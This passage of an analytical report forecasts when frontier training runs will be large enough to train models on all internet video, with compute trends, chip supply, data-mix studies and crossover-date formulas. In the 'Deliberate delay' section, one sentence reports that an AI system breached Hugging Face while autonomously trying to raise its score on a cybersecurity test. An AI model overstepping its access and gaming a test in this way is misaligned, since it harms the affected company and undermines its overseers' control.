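The last column gives training compute, estimated with the usual rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens. Even the revised model has 4.5 times as many active parameters as the 100-billion-parameter model in the fixed-size rule.

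Anthropic's figure is good evidence that developers can now build very strong models without very large runs, and OpenAI's loss data suggests the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Compute alone seems unlikely to explain such a sudden change. Nesov thinks that new training methods in 2026 had the same effect as using about three times as much compute.

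Better methods don't much reduce the compute needed to process video, because a model of a given size uses the same compute per token however much it learns from each one. If developers get more of their progress from better methods, they have less reason to enlarge their runs, and it will take longer for frontier runs to become large enough to train on most internet video.

### What makes up the fivefold growth

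Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models grows fivefold each year. It fits this trend to the five largest models at each date, and today's five used about 10,000 times as much compute as the five largest in 2020.

Dividing that by the 3.5-fold growth in training costs leaves a factor of about 1.4 for cheaper compute, close to the 1.49 for chip price-performance:

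**3.5 (spending) × about 1.4 (cheaper compute) ≈ 5**

The fivefold annual growth already includes gains from better chips, so multiplying it by another 1.49 per year would count those gains twice. The projected run would then be almost five times too large after four years, and the crossover date would be about a year too early.

Epoch AI also divides the growth in a second way, into more chips, faster chips and longer runs. It found that run length grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 models and that, in a smaller sample, utilization may have added another factor of 1.1. The fivefold total already includes these factors. Longer runs use more chip-hours, so they also contribute to the 3.5-fold growth in cost.

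### The case for continued growth

Spending by the leading developers is still rising quickly. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. It has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

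These totals include the compute that serves users, so they measure what a company could put into a training run rather than what it actually uses for one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of about fourfold a year, the same as in the base case.

Individual sites are also large enough for much bigger runs. xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, it could complete a run of 4.7e27 FLOP in three months, more than nine times the Grok 4 estimate. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The base case for that date is a run of 1.6e28 FLOP, which Hyperion could complete in about four months.

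A company is unlikely to use a whole site for one run, and xAI has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. But the hardware the base case needs until at least early 2028 already exists or is under construction. After that, developers will depend on sites they haven't finished planning. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a developer who wants one for a run in 2029 would need to start building by about the end of 2026 or early 2027.

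### The supply of chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Frontier training runs can grow faster than that for a while, because the companies that train frontier models can take a larger share of the chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% after five. By then they couldn't grow much faster than the total. If Google, Meta and xAI expanded at the same pace, the spare chips would run out sooner.

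Speeding up chip production enough to avoid this would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the spare chips are gone, fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

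This is the strongest reason to expect growth to slow before 2030. It doesn't imply a sudden stop, since a company with a fixed stock of chips can still use more of them for its largest run.

### Power and the other physical limits

In its earlier study of growth to 2030, Epoch AI estimated how large a run each physical limit would allow:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1e28 to 3e29 |
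| Power across several US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays within and between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The power estimates start from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4e25 FLOP to train. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

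Six gigawatts is several times what Colossus 2 uses, but it is within OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast more than 10 in 2027, though spread over many sites. The assumption of 8-bit training is less safe, because Nesov now suspects that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 16-bit numbers. If developers still use 16-bit numbers in 2030, the same run would need about 11 gigawatts.

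Epoch AI assumed that images, video and audio could triple the amount of training data. Using its data limit in a forecast about video is therefore partly circular, because part of that limit already depends on developers training on video.

### Who pays

Financing probably isn't the immediate bottleneck on AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes this from the case of Anthropic, which has kept adding infrastructure that costs far more than it earns. Anthropic's revenue also grew twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*), but the company still lost $23.3 billion that quarter.

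Anthropic has disclosed more than $895 billion in planned spending, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of it due before the end of 2030. Compute spending that started at $40 billion a year and quadrupled annually would total $448 billion in about two years. To make the same sum last until the end of 2030, Anthropic could increase its spending by only about 50% a year. With chips improving by 49% a year, its compute would then grow about 2.2-fold a year.

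Anthropic's current commitments, though large, pay for fourfold growth only until about late 2028. The company will presumably sign more contracts, so this isn't a forecast of what it will spend.

### How long a run can last

Developers can't keep making runs longer, because a long run ties them to old chips and old methods. Suppose a model has to be ready by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the developer more computing time, but starting later gives access to better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, the value of a run that lasts *T* years is proportional to:

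**T × e^(−gT)**

This is highest when the run length T equals 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which combine to 4.05-fold. So *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

If past trends continue, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% interval spans August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing makes up for it, growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, or from fourfold to about 2.9-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

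The limit could also be lower than nine months if training methods are improving faster than they used to. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the best run length is under six months. But Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining existing models instead of always starting again. This lets a developer add new methods along the way, and makes it harder to tell where one run ends and the next begins.

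### Compute for everything else

A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 40,000 H100-years at 40% utilization. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply 1.7 million H100-years in a year, more than 40 times as much. Most of a leading developer's compute must therefore go to serving users, running experiments, training other models, or reinforcement learning, rather than to a single run of that size.

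These uses could grow faster than training runs. Developers need more chips to serve their customers as revenue rises, and AI agents that work for hours use far more compute than a short chat. Researchers also need compute to find better methods, which have recently lowered loss quickly. Total compute could then quadruple every year while the largest run only doubled or tripled.

Reinforcement learning has a different effect because it is part of the training run. Estimates of training compute such as McCandlish's include it, but it involves practising tasks, not processing raw data. A developer who spent half of a run's compute on it would have half left for text, images and video combined.

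A developer that considered a very large run worthwhile could get well ahead of the trend by taking chips from other work. For example, a quarter of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have completed a run of about 1.3e27 FLOP in three months.

### Deliberate delay

Some developers have also begun to slow down on purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to manage the risks. It proposes laws that would pace frontier development and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

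In the essay, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. He said the main reasons were to improve the security around the model's parameters and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

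OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach happened while an AI system was autonomously trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test.

A single six-week delay hardly affects the forecast. If training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow about 17% in six weeks, and another company may have a larger run under way. Regular delays would matter more. If every developer took 58 weeks to achieve what used to be a year's growth, annual growth would fall from fourfold to about 3.5-fold.

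An agreed limit could have a much larger effect, depending on what it restricted. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and pass each one only when they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A limit on text loss wouldn't directly restrict training compute, and a developer who had reached it might have compute to spare for video. A cap on training compute would delay the crossover for as long as the cap lasted.

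### Projections to 2031

Epoch AI estimates that training runs of 2e29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030. It extended fourfold annual growth in training compute and checked that growth against the physical limits above.

Nesov instead starts from the hardware a developer is likely to have and the size of model it could afford to serve. In an earlier post on model sizes through 2031, he projected a run of about 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031, which implies growth of only about 2.2-fold a year. The base case is fairly close to his figure in mid-2028, at 3.2e28 FLOP, but about nine times higher in mid-2031, at 2e30.

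His newer estimates are lower. He had expected the first frontier model built for 2027 hardware to take 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, but in December 2026 he guessed that Anthropic's postponed run would take about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The two runs would take about the same amount of chip time on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which does 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit. The lower estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a smaller cluster. But the 16-bit run would do a quarter as many operations, so it could process only a quarter as much video with the same model.

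The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, starts from chip production. It projects that the world's AI compute will grow about 2.25-fold a year to 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, with the leading developer holding 15% to 20%. Chip supply has since grown faster, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. The scenario was more aggressive about training runs, with a fictional company finishing a run of 1e27 FLOP in 2025 and building data centers for one of 1e28 FLOP. Real developers seem to have used their extra chips for other work.

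These are the run sizes that different growth rates imply:

| Assumption | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 in mid-2025, growing fivefold a year | 1.3e28 | 6.3e28 | 1.6e30 |
| Base case: the same start, growing fourfold | 8e27 | 3.2e28 | 5.1e29 |
| Fourfold until mid-2028, then 2.5-fold | 8e27 | 3.2e28 | 2e29 |
| 2.5-fold throughout | 3.1e27 | 7.8e27 | 4.9e28 |
| 1.5e27 in January 2027, then 2.5-fold | 2.4e27 | 5.9e27 | 3.7e28 |

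The third row is the most plausible of the faster paths, because it assumes that the leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips only until supply runs short. It also reaches Epoch AI's figure for 2030. The last row fits the evidence from late 2026 better, but it relies on one outside guess about one company, and xAI, Google or OpenAI may have a larger run under way.

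## How much of a frontier run developers would spend on video

The base case assumes that the whole frontier run is used for video. A developer training a general-purpose model would probably use between 5% and 50% of the run for video, with 20% as a middle guess. The range is wide because researchers have mostly tested the benefits of video in small models, and their results don't settle how much video a large model should be trained on.

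### Data mixes so far

In its 2024 study of growth to 2030, Epoch AI found that images made up 10% to 40% of the training data of multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. The share was 37% for Meta's Chameleon, 17% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL and allegedly 15% for GPT-4. Since compute per token is roughly constant, these are also roughly the shares of pretraining compute spent on images.

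In 2026, Tong and colleagues trained models on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of other data, which in one version was all video. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, image-text data made up at most 23% of the tokens. But researchers often choose a ratio because it makes a clean comparison, so an even split in an experiment is weak evidence of the ratio a company would choose.

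A frontier run could also contain very little video if the company trains its video models separately. Even 5% of a mid-2025 frontier run would be about 2.5e25 FLOP, roughly 350 times the estimated compute of the HunyuanVideo generator.

### The text shortage

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the stock of public text written by people is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. They expected language models to start using all of it between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval).

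The base-case video stock is 2.3 quadrillion tokens, about 7.5 times the text stock. If a developer trained on all the text and made one pass over all the video, 88% of the tokens would be video. The share would be 67% at Gemini's default of 70 tokens per second of video, and 43% if the developer used only a tenth of the video at the base-case rate.

Vladimir Nesov's projections to 2031 imply an even greater need for extra data. He assumed that developers have about 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, and that a very sparse model should train on 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 2e28 FLOP in 2028 would then need 900 trillion tokens, or 4.5 times the supply. Filling the gap with video at 258 tokens per second would take 31% of the base-case stock and make video at least 78% of the training data. A run of 2.2e29 FLOP in 2031 would need 15 times the supply, and one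 pass over the entire base-case video stock would not fill that gap.

In Nesov's projection for 2028, developers make up for the shortage of text by making the model about twice as large as it would otherwise be and going through the data about twice, rather than by training on video. His later estimates also make the shortage less urgent. His revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models was 60 tokens per active parameter, or about 27 trillion tokens in total. At that ratio, the run that Anthropic postponed to January 2027 would need about 120 trillion tokens, well below the central estimate for text alone, and a run would use up 300 trillion tokens at about 9e27 FLOP. Runs reach that size in the summer of 2027 in the base case, but not until about the end of 2028 if they grow 2.5-fold a year from Nesov's estimate for the postponed run.

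In 2022, the same group predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It pushed the date back after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, and that repeating data a few times did little harm.

Developers can also keep enlarging the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could be equivalent to up to 100 times more compute-optimal scaling before progress levelled off. A text shortage therefore gives developers a reason to try video, but they have other options if video doesn't help much.

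### Evidence on physical prediction

Video seems to help models predict how things move. Besides planning robot movements, V-JEPA 2 did well on tests without robots. Assran and colleagues report that it reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, which requires recognizing motions. On a set of kitchen videos, its five best guesses included the person's next action about 40% of the time, more often than earlier models built for that task.

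Tong and colleagues tested how much specialized data a navigation model needs. Their model received four frames and a movement command written as text, and predicted what the camera would see next. To plan a route, a program searched possible sequences of movements for one whose predicted view matched the goal. With total training data fixed at 200 billion tokens, planning stopped improving noticeably once navigation data reached 1% of the total. The model could also follow commands in ordinary English, such as an instruction to get out of the shadow, although it had not trained on such commands.

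They similarly found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of unlabeled video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

This is good evidence for including some video, but much weaker evidence for including most of the internet's video, because the experiments used so little. Tong and colleagues added 50 billion tokens of video in their main navigation test. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, that is about 54,000 hours, or 0.002% of the base-case stock. Assran and colleagues gained only one percentage point when they used 11 times as many videos.

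### The Rubik's Cube study

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues studied a harder kind of prediction, which requires keeping track of things the camera can't see. Each of their computer-generated videos starts with a solved 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube and shows nine turns. The camera stays still and shows three faces, so only 12 of the 24 stickers are visible. The model receives the first frame and a written list of the turns, and has to generate the rest of the video. A sticker can disappear and come back several turns later, so the model has to keep track of the hidden stickers too.

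A cube is useful because the researchers know exactly what every frame should look like. They counted a frame as correct only if all 12 visible stickers had the right color after a turn. They trained models of seven sizes, from about 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos each without repeating any. They tested them on 100 new sequences of turns.

The results below are for models that generate compressed frames one at a time. A PF-day is 1e15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

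| Model | Training compute | Frames correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | About 0.1 PF-days | 44.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | About 0.1 PF-days | 0.3% |
| 550 million parameters | 1.33 PF-days | 67.1% |
| 1 billion parameters | 3.14 PF-days | 83.7% |
| 20 million parameters, also trained to predict sticker colors | 0.0445 PF-days | 67.3% |

The 70-million-parameter model probably led early because it trained on many more videos with the same compute, but small models soon stop improving much. A model with 120 million parameters got 48.1% of frames right after 5 million videos and 49.3% after 8 million. The largest model eventually did much better, but it needed about 30 times as much compute as the 70-million-parameter model had used to reach 44.6%.

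Loss was a poor guide to which model was more accurate. After 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model, but it got 3.7% of frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Within a single model, loss and accuracy generally improved together.

One likely reason is that the loss covers the whole picture, so a model can lower the loss by drawing the cube's shape and movement more precisely while still getting the stickers wrong. One 270-million-parameter model drew a convincing cube after 0.034 PF-days, but needed about 17 times as much compute to draw every visible sticker correctly after four turns.

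The researchers also measured the loss while giving the model the true earlier frames, whereas a model generating a whole video has to build on its own mistakes. In a separate test, they gave the billion-parameter model the true frames up to the start of each turn. Its accuracy after the ninth turn rose from 10% to 45%, so accumulated mistakes explain many but not all of the errors. Another model performed the ninth turn correctly in 81% of videos but had all the visible stickers right in only 0.3%, because some stickers were usually already wrong before the turn.

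Hidden stickers were the main difficulty. When the researchers showed all six faces, the accuracy of a model with about 270 million parameters rose from 35% to 93%. Training a model to predict both the video and the sticker colors also helped. A model trained this way with 20 million parameters matched an ordinary video model with 550 million, using about a thirtieth of the compute.

A synthetic task like this can show that realistic video doesn't prove a model understands what is happening, and that judging video training by its loss could mislead a developer. It can't show how much compute internet video needs, because internet video is far more varied than nine turns of a cube, and most online videos don't come with a list of the actions in them. It is also usually enough to know roughly where an object in those videos has gone.

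The cube models trained only on cubes, so the study doesn't test whether video makes a general-purpose model better at anything else. And nobody has exact labels for the hidden objects in billions of hours of YouTube footage. Still, a thirtyfold saving suggests some developers may get more from a modest amount of simulated or labeled video than from an enormous amount of raw footage.

### Whether video helps or hurts language

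Controlled studies mostly find that adding pictures or video to the training data has very little effect on a model's language ability. They usually measure this with perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on text and raw video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a model trained on the same text alone, but did slightly worse on a different collection of text. Captioned images did more harm than video. The harm came largely from the captions, apparently because they are unlike ordinary writing.

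*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) gives a less favorable result for video. Its experiments used 50 billion tokens each of text and visual data. Adding video raised perplexity by 0.052 and natural photographs raised it by 0.075, but pictures of a single solid color lowered it by 0.211. The paper's proposed explanation is that simple images help learning from text and learning from images support each other, while complicated ones compete with text for the model's limited capacity.

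Tong and colleagues' models of similar size had perplexities of around 13 to 15, so an increase of 0.052 is probably less than half a percent. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also used a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is chance. The disagreement about video is therefore not very important. In both studies, text helped a model learn to generate pictures much more than pictures helped it learn language.

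In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same documents, but for one model in each pair they replaced every image with blank padding and left the text unchanged. Across six model sizes, removing the images changed the loss on ordinary text by an average of 0.006%, and average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also very similar.

Training on images did help with some text-only spatial problems. In the largest model, with 3 billion active parameters, the most consistent gains were in locating objects, navigating and planning sequences of moves. Gains in geometry and physical common sense were less reliable. These models trained on still images and predicted only text, so video could have a different effect. Still, this is some of the better evidence that visual training can improve reasoning on problems that don't include an image.

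Most of these comparisons add visual data while holding the amount of text constant, but a developer with a fixed compute budget has to cut something to make room for visual data. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* estimates that with 3 tokens of image-text data for every 10 of text, matching a text-only model's loss takes about 17% more total compute. That is less than the 30% expected if both kinds of data were simply added together, so the image-text data must replace some of the ordinary text.

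The text that came with the images probably explains most of that saving. Wu and colleagues used the same mix of data, and blanking out the images barely changed the loss on ordinary text. Raw video has no captions, so a developer who adds it might get little of that saving.

Developers would also have to decide when to add video. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that models which start visual training late rely on what they learned from text and make less use of the pictures. If that holds for large models, developers would want video in the main run from the start, where it competes directly with text. Hwang and colleagues did improve a finished language model by adding video, but the gains soon levelled off.

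### Other uses for the compute

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could fill the same gap as video. Epoch AI estimated that generating enough good synthetic data for a new model might take about as much compute as training it. In its example, the new model uses ten times as much training compute as the older model that generates the data. The older model makes up for this by reasoning step by step, which improves its output but takes about ten times as much compute. If the run's budget also covers generation, about half of it would be unavailable for training on video.

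That estimate is speculative, but there is a precedent for spending even more. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, as to train the program's network.

Synthetic data and reinforcement learning work best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Developers can easily see the benefit of spending more there, and coding is a large part of what they sell, but the benefit of another 100 million hours of video is much less certain. Nesov has suggested that developers who run short of text will put spare compute into things like video, provided reinforcement learning doesn't need most of it.

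### Low, middle and high allocations

The video allocation is the share of the run spent on pretraining multiplied by the share of pretraining spent on video. Neither share is known for future runs, so the values below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Allocation | Pretraining, share of run | Video, share of pretraining | Video, share of run | Cost to everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
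| Low | 50% | 10% | 5% | About two weeks of growth |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 20% | About two months |
| High | 100% | 50% | 50% | Six months |

The last column assumes that frontier runs grow fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer who spends half of a run on video has as much compute left for everything else as a whole run used six months earlier.

The low allocation uses the bottom of Epoch AI's range for images. It suits a developer who wants a model that understands video but sees no sign that more footage improves the model's other abilities. This would be a sensible choice on the evidence so far.

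The middle allocation uses the top of that range. This is high for video alone, but text will probably be scarcer than in 2024, and video can replace many of the still images. A two-month delay also seems acceptable if it makes the model better at navigation and physical prediction.

The high allocation uses the even split from Tong and colleagues' experiments and leaves no compute for reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data. Few companies competing to sell coding agents would accept a six-month setback for the rest of the model. Google might have the most reason to, because it owns YouTube.

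These shares assume that developers keep enlarging their models. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all 300 trillion tokens of text takes only 1.8e26 FLOP, about a third of a frontier run in mid-2025. Developers who kept their models that small would soon have far more compute than they could use on text, which would make the high allocation much more plausible.

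## Calculating the crossover date

Under the base-case inputs, frontier runs become large enough around March 2026 to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on all internet video. If the developer enlarges the model in step with the data, the date moves to April 2031. Scenarios that change several inputs together give dates from 2025 to the 2040s.

### The formula

The calculation needs six quantities:

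- **A** is the compute available for video in a frontier run at the start date.
- **N** is the compute needed at the start date for the chosen share of the video.
- **g** is the yearly growth in the size of frontier runs.
- **v** is the yearly growth in the video stock.
- **k** is the yearly fall in the token rate, so k = 2 means that the rate halves every year.
- **a** is 1 under the fixed-size rule and 2 under the compute-optimal rule.

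After *t* years, the compute available is A × g^t. The number of tokens changes by a factor of (v ÷ k)^t, because a larger stock of video adds tokens and better compression reduces them. The compute needed is therefore N × (v ÷ k)^(at), with *a* in the exponent because doubling the tokens doubles the compute under the fixed-size rule and quadruples it under the compute-optimal rule.

At the crossover date the two are equal:

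**A × g^t = N × (v ÷ k)^(at)**

Taking natural logarithms (ln) turns the powers into multiplication:

**ln A + t ln g = ln N + at (ln v − ln k)**

Solving for *t* gives the number of years to the crossover:

**t = ln(N ÷ A) ÷ (ln g + a ln k − a ln v)**

The numerator measures how far short the run falls at the start date, and the denominator measures how fast the gap closes each year. A negative answer means the training already fit at the start date. If the denominator were zero or negative, the crossover would never come. With runs growing fourfold a year and no gain in compression, this would happen under the compute-optimal rule only if the stock of video at least doubled every year, far above its likely annual growth of 4% to 25%.

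The formula assumes constant growth rates. If growth slows partway, the calculation needs two stages. Suppose the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year until mid-2028 and 2.5-fold a year after that. Training a compute-optimal model on all the video takes about 3,090 times the compute of the mid-2025 run. Three years of fourfold growth multiply compute by 64, so it must then grow by another factor of 48. At 2.5-fold a year, that takes another 4.2 years, so the crossover comes in September 2032 instead of April 2031.

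### The base case, line by line

The base case holds the stock and the token rate constant, so v and k are both 1 and their logarithms are zero. The denominator is then just ln g, which is 1.386 for g = 4.

| Step | All video, fixed-size rule | All video, compute-optimal rule | 10% of video, compute-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of video | 8.8e12 | 8.8e12 | 8.8e11 |
| Tokens, at 258 per second | 2.27e15 | 2.27e15 | 2.27e14 |
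| Compute needed (N) | 1.36e27 | 1.55e30 | 1.55e28 |
| Compute available in mid-2025 (A) | 5e26 | 5e26 | 5e26 |
| N ÷ A | 2.72 | 3,090 | 30.9 |
| ln(N ÷ A) | 1.00 | 8.04 | 3.43 |
| Divided by 1.386 | 0.72 years | 5.80 years | 2.48 years |
| Crossover date | March 2026 | April 2031 | About the start of 2028 |

Training on the 1% share fits within the compute budget of the mid-2025 run under either rule. Even a compute-optimal model would take only 1.5e26 FLOP, less than a third of that budget.

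The April 2031 date is the least plausible of the three. Training on that schedule would require a run almost eight times as large as the 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030, and a model with 114 trillion active parameters. Training on a tenth of the video would require a more plausible run, but the model would still have 11 trillion active parameters.

### If the token rate halves every year

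Suppose tokenizers improve much faster than they have so far, and the number of tokens per second of video halves every year from mid-2025. Under the compute-optimal rule, the denominator becomes ln 4 + 2 ln 2, or 2.77, which is exactly double the earlier value. The wait for all the video would then fall from 5.8 years to 2.9, moving the crossover to May 2028. By then a second of video would take about 35 tokens, and the model would need about 15 trillion active parameters.

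Compression has improved by only about 20% to 25% a year at similar quality. At 22% a year, the crossover falls around the start of 2030. If the stock of video also grows 11% a year, the crossover moves to August 2030.

Limisiewicz and colleagues' results for text suggest that the best model size depends on the footage rather than the number of tokens. If so, halving the token rate every year would put the crossover in May 2029 instead of May 2028.

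Under the fixed-size rule, halving the rate moves the date only from March 2026 to the end of 2025, because the gap was already small.

### Three scenarios

In practice, model size and the number of tokens per second of video tend to increase together. A developer who wants a modest model that recognizes what happens in a video can use few tokens per second and will have compute to spare. A much larger model needs far more compute, and its developer may also want more detail, which requires more tokens per second.

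| Input | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | One per 100 tokens | One per 20 tokens |
| Tokens per second in mid-2025 | 70 | 258 | 258 |
| Compression gain per year | 22% | 22% | None |
| Growth of the stock per year | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Frontier run | 5e26 in mid-2025 | 5e26 in mid-2025 | 1.5e27 in January 2027 |
| Growth of runs per year | Fivefold | Threefold | 2.5-fold |
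| Video allocation | 50% | 20% | 5% |

The early scenario uses Gemini's default token rate and the growth rate from Epoch AI's trend for language models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that growth rate is fourfold to sixfold, so the base case's growth rate is at the lower end of the interval.

The middle scenario uses 100 tokens per parameter because most studies of video models found higher ratios than the text rule's 20. As a compromise, it assumes that training compute triples each year. Compute is then 2.6e27 FLOP in January 2027, somewhat more than Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's postponed run, and passes 1e29 FLOP in the spring of 2030. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* similarly projects that training clusters costing over $100 billion will support runs of about 1e29 FLOP by 2030.

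In the late scenario, developers find that video adds little to their models, tokenizers stop improving, and the text rule holds for video. Training compute follows Nesov's estimate. Extrapolating back from that estimate at 2.5-fold growth a year gives 3.8e26 FLOP in mid-2025, the starting date for all three scenarios.

| Case | 1% of video | 10% of video | All video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, fixed-size rule | Before mid-2025 | Before mid-2025 | March 2026 |
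| Base case, compute-optimal rule | Before mid-2025 | About the start of 2028 | April 2031 |
| Early | Before mid-2025 | Before mid-2025 | September 2025 |
| Middle | Before mid-2025 | Early 2028 | Late 2031 |
| Late | Mid-2028 | About the start of 2035 | About 2041 |

The middle scenario starts with the same gap as the compute-optimal base case. Using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 cuts the compute needed to a fifth, but giving video only 20% of the run also cuts the compute available to a fifth. The two scenarios reach different dates only because their growth rates differ. The middle scenario's models are far more plausible, with about 1.8 trillion active parameters for a tenth of the video and 13 trillion for all of it.

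The 2041 date should not be taken literally, because the calculation assumes 16 years of steady growth and a model with about 600 trillion active parameters, built by a developer who devotes only 5% of a training run to video. It supports only the broader conclusion that, under these assumptions, the full stock of video will stay out of reach for well over a decade.

The middle and late scenarios also assume that the developer sizes the model for the video alone. If one model trains on text and video together, the best model size is larger, so each video token takes more compute. In the middle scenario, video is 40% of pretraining, so total tokens and the best model size are both 2.5 times larger than for video alone. Sizing the model for text and video together would delay the middle dates by about eight or nine months.

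### Dates that have already passed

A date in the past means that the training would have fit within a frontier run of that time, not that anyone has done it. The largest training sets developers have described are around 0.1% of the stock.

Runs may also not have followed the base-case trend. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 is still the largest run whose size is publicly known. Its 5e26 FLOP could train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 37% of internet video. A run of 1e27 FLOP, roughly what outside estimates give for the largest models of 2026, could cover 73%. If runs follow Nesov's estimate instead of the base case, the whole stock fits from about November 2026.

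So at least one training run has probably already used enough compute to train a model of that size on more than half of internet video, had the developer used all of that compute for video.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, however, each took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. That much compute could train a 100-billion-parameter model on at most 7% of the video, or 1.5% if video got a fifth of the compute. Other companies' models may take more. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but can't see their data, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

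A developer who kept pretraining an existing model could also spread the video over several runs. If the developer did one run a year, each with four times the compute of the last, all the earlier runs together would add only a third to the compute of the latest one. For a model of fixed size, that would bring the crossover forward by about two and a half months.

### Comparison with Epoch AI's data limit

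The closest published projection is in Epoch AI's 2024 study of growth to 2030, which estimated that text, images, video and audio would support training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI calculated how large a training run the available data could support, while the crossover calculation uses the projected size of training runs to find when one will be large enough to train on most internet video.

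Both can use the same arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the familiar 0.3 × tokens². Its study has two slightly different ranges for the data available, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens in one place and 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion in another. The second range reproduces the published run sizes:

- 0.3 × (4.5e14)² = 6e28 FLOP
- 0.3 × (2.3e16)² = 1.6e32 FLOP, or roughly 2e32

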